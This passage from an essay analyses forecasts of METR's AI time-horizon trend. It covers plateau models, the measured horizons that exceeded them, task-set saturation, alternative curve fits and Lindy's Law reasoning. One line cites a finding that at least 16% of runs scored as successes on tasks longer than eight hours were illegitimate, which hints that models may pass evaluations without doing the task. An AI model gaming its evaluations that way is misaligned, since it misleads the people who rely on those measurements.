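The paper also offers a reason to expect a plateau. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and *reasoning*, meaning training that teaches a model to work through a problem step by step before answering:

h = γ1·b·(1 + γ2·r)

Both b (base models) and r (reasoning) follow logistic curves over time, and r is zero for models without reasoning. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, growth looked exponential because reasoning began to improve rapidly as base models were slowing down, and it would end without another breakthrough.

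The mean squared error was 204 with logistics for b and r, and 2,875 with exponentials. That gap is weak evidence for saturation. The exponential version includes METR's simple exponential as a special case, yet its error is more than eight times that of the simple exponential. This is possible because Ge and colleagues fitted both versions to success on individual tasks but scored them on horizons in minutes.

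They also prove that a product of logistics with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first and eventually levels off. The factors' percentage growth rates add up, so with three factors that each start growing at rate k, the product's growth rate starts at 3k, then drops to about 2k, k and finally zero. This rate can only fall, whereas METR's series sped up. The fitted model can speed up, but only because of the 1 inside its bracket, which the theorem leaves out.

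### What METR measured next

Later horizons passed the fitted plateau by a wide margin.

| Model | Published | Horizon | Multiple of the 3.4-hour plateau |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | at least 4.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week | about 12 |

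METR published the first of these seven weeks before the preprint's date, but the preprint's data ended one model too early to include it. The figure for Opus 4.6 was originally about 14.5 hours, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR lowered it after correcting a modelling mistake in March. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a very wide 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but even its lower end is well above the plateau. The last row comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), an account of METR's November update, and the multiple assumes a 40-hour week.

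The two-part model's forecast was also too low. It stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened. That exponential, fitted to the same 15 models, reaches only about five hours by July, when METR had already measured at least 16 hours.

The exponential forecast was also too low, though by less. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, a doubling time of seven months gives a horizon of about eight hours in September 2026, a fifth of the work week that METR reported for GPT-6 Astra. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, forecast faster growth, with a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative.

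Errors in the human times are unlikely to reconcile the plateau with the measured horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon would still be more than five hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the check could not rule out a bias from using more skilled people on harder tasks.

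### A test suite that ran out of long tasks

A time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but METR can measure one well only if its tasks are long enough. The expanded task set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had just 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Within weeks, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described this set as nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

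Running out of tasks affects a horizon differently from a benchmark score. The score flattens, while the horizon becomes unstable. Solving the formula for h gives

h = t·(p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

If β is 1 and the longest tasks take eight hours, a success rate of 75% on them implies a horizon of 24 hours, 80% implies 32 hours, and 85% implies 45 hours. The results on a few tasks can move the estimate from one of these values to another. Metavert cites a finding that reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

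Another group had the same problem measuring the time horizon of models that answer without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* could only place the model's horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour, because the model had solved nearly everything in the test. Even 8 minutes was above the group's earlier median forecast of 7 minutes by 2028.

METR responded by adding much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal, the horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months, but most of the human times in the new task set are estimates.

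Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose almost linearly, so a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A steady rise in ability could therefore produce a burst of growth in the horizon as models crossed the flat stretch, followed by an apparent slowdown, without any ceiling.

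### Four curves that fit equally well

Moss's reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, avoids the choice between minutes and logarithms by modelling success on each task directly. It gives every AI model an ability and every task a difficulty, as examiners do with students and exam questions. Difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time humans take plus a random amount, since two tasks of the same length may not be equally hard. Ability follows one of four curves over time: a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon; a quadratic, which speeds up; a power law, which can speed up or slow down; or an S-curve with a ceiling.

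All four fitted the available data about equally well, but gave very different dates for long horizons. The table shows the average crossing dates at 50% success.

| Ability curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

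Going from one month to 125 years takes about 10.6 doublings. Each doubling takes about 4.4 months on the straight line and an average of 2.4 months on the quadratic. A forecaster who gave the four curves equal weight would put the chance of never crossing at about a quarter. Almost all of that probability would come from including a saturating curve, which the data neither favour nor rule out.

A METR researcher replied that including older models, back to GPT-2, would probably make the straight line or a slightly accelerating power law fit better. Moss refitted the curves to all the data and still found little difference in fit, partly because growth sped up around 2024 and no single smooth curve fits that change well. The date when the straight line reaches one month also depends on how reliable the model has to be. Requiring 80% success on a randomly chosen task moves it from September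 2028 to October 2030.

The saturating curve here, which differs from the one Ge and colleagues fitted, limits ability. Ability corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, so a modest further gain in ability can still multiply the horizon many times. A forecast that AI progress will follow an S-curve is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which quantity levels off.

### Assuming that a trend will last as long again

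The blogger Scott Alexander used the Wharton paper by Ge and colleagues as his leading example of a forecast that levels off too soon. In his essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he grants that every exponential must end, but argues that it need not end at the time someone analyses it. Forecasters have made the same mistake with falling birth rates and the growth of solar power. He writes that the best remedy is to understand what drives the trend. For someone who knows nothing about that, he recommends *Lindy's Law*, the rule that a process will last about as long again as it already has.

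The rule follows from assuming that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within another x years is

x / (T + x)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so T is seven years. The formula then gives a 2/9, or 22%, chance that the era ends within two years, and a median of seven more years. The average is infinite because very long survivals remain too probable, though Alexander calls seven years the average. He also admits he does not know what the assumed distribution would mean for AI.

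The result depends heavily on the starting date used for T. Alexander defines T as the time since the trend last changed shape, and METR's series changed shape in 2024, when its growth sped up. Counted from the release of the first reasoning model in September 2024, T was about 1.75 years in mid-2026, and the chance of another change within two years rises to 53%. That change could be a further acceleration rather than saturation, but the higher probability still gives much less support for extrapolating the current rate.

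The moment of analysis also isn't random, because people argue about a trend once it has become impressive, which may be late in its course. Alexander's list of forecasts that flattened a curve too early omits successful ones, such as the February 2020 forecast of Chinese COVID-19 cases outside Hubei.

Alexander accepts that knowledge of the causes can replace the rule. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the faster recent growth, puts it at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because *reinforcement learning*, training by trial and error, should by then take up a sizable share of spending on computing. That share cannot exceed 100%, so this is an argument for saturation with a known external ceiling. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, since doubling every 3.6 months is still a tenfold increase each year.

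Even if the trend continues, forecasters who want a date for the automation of real work need a series that measures that work, and METR's horizons mostly cover tasks that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own figures, though part of that gap could reflect differences in how the companies choose and score tasks.
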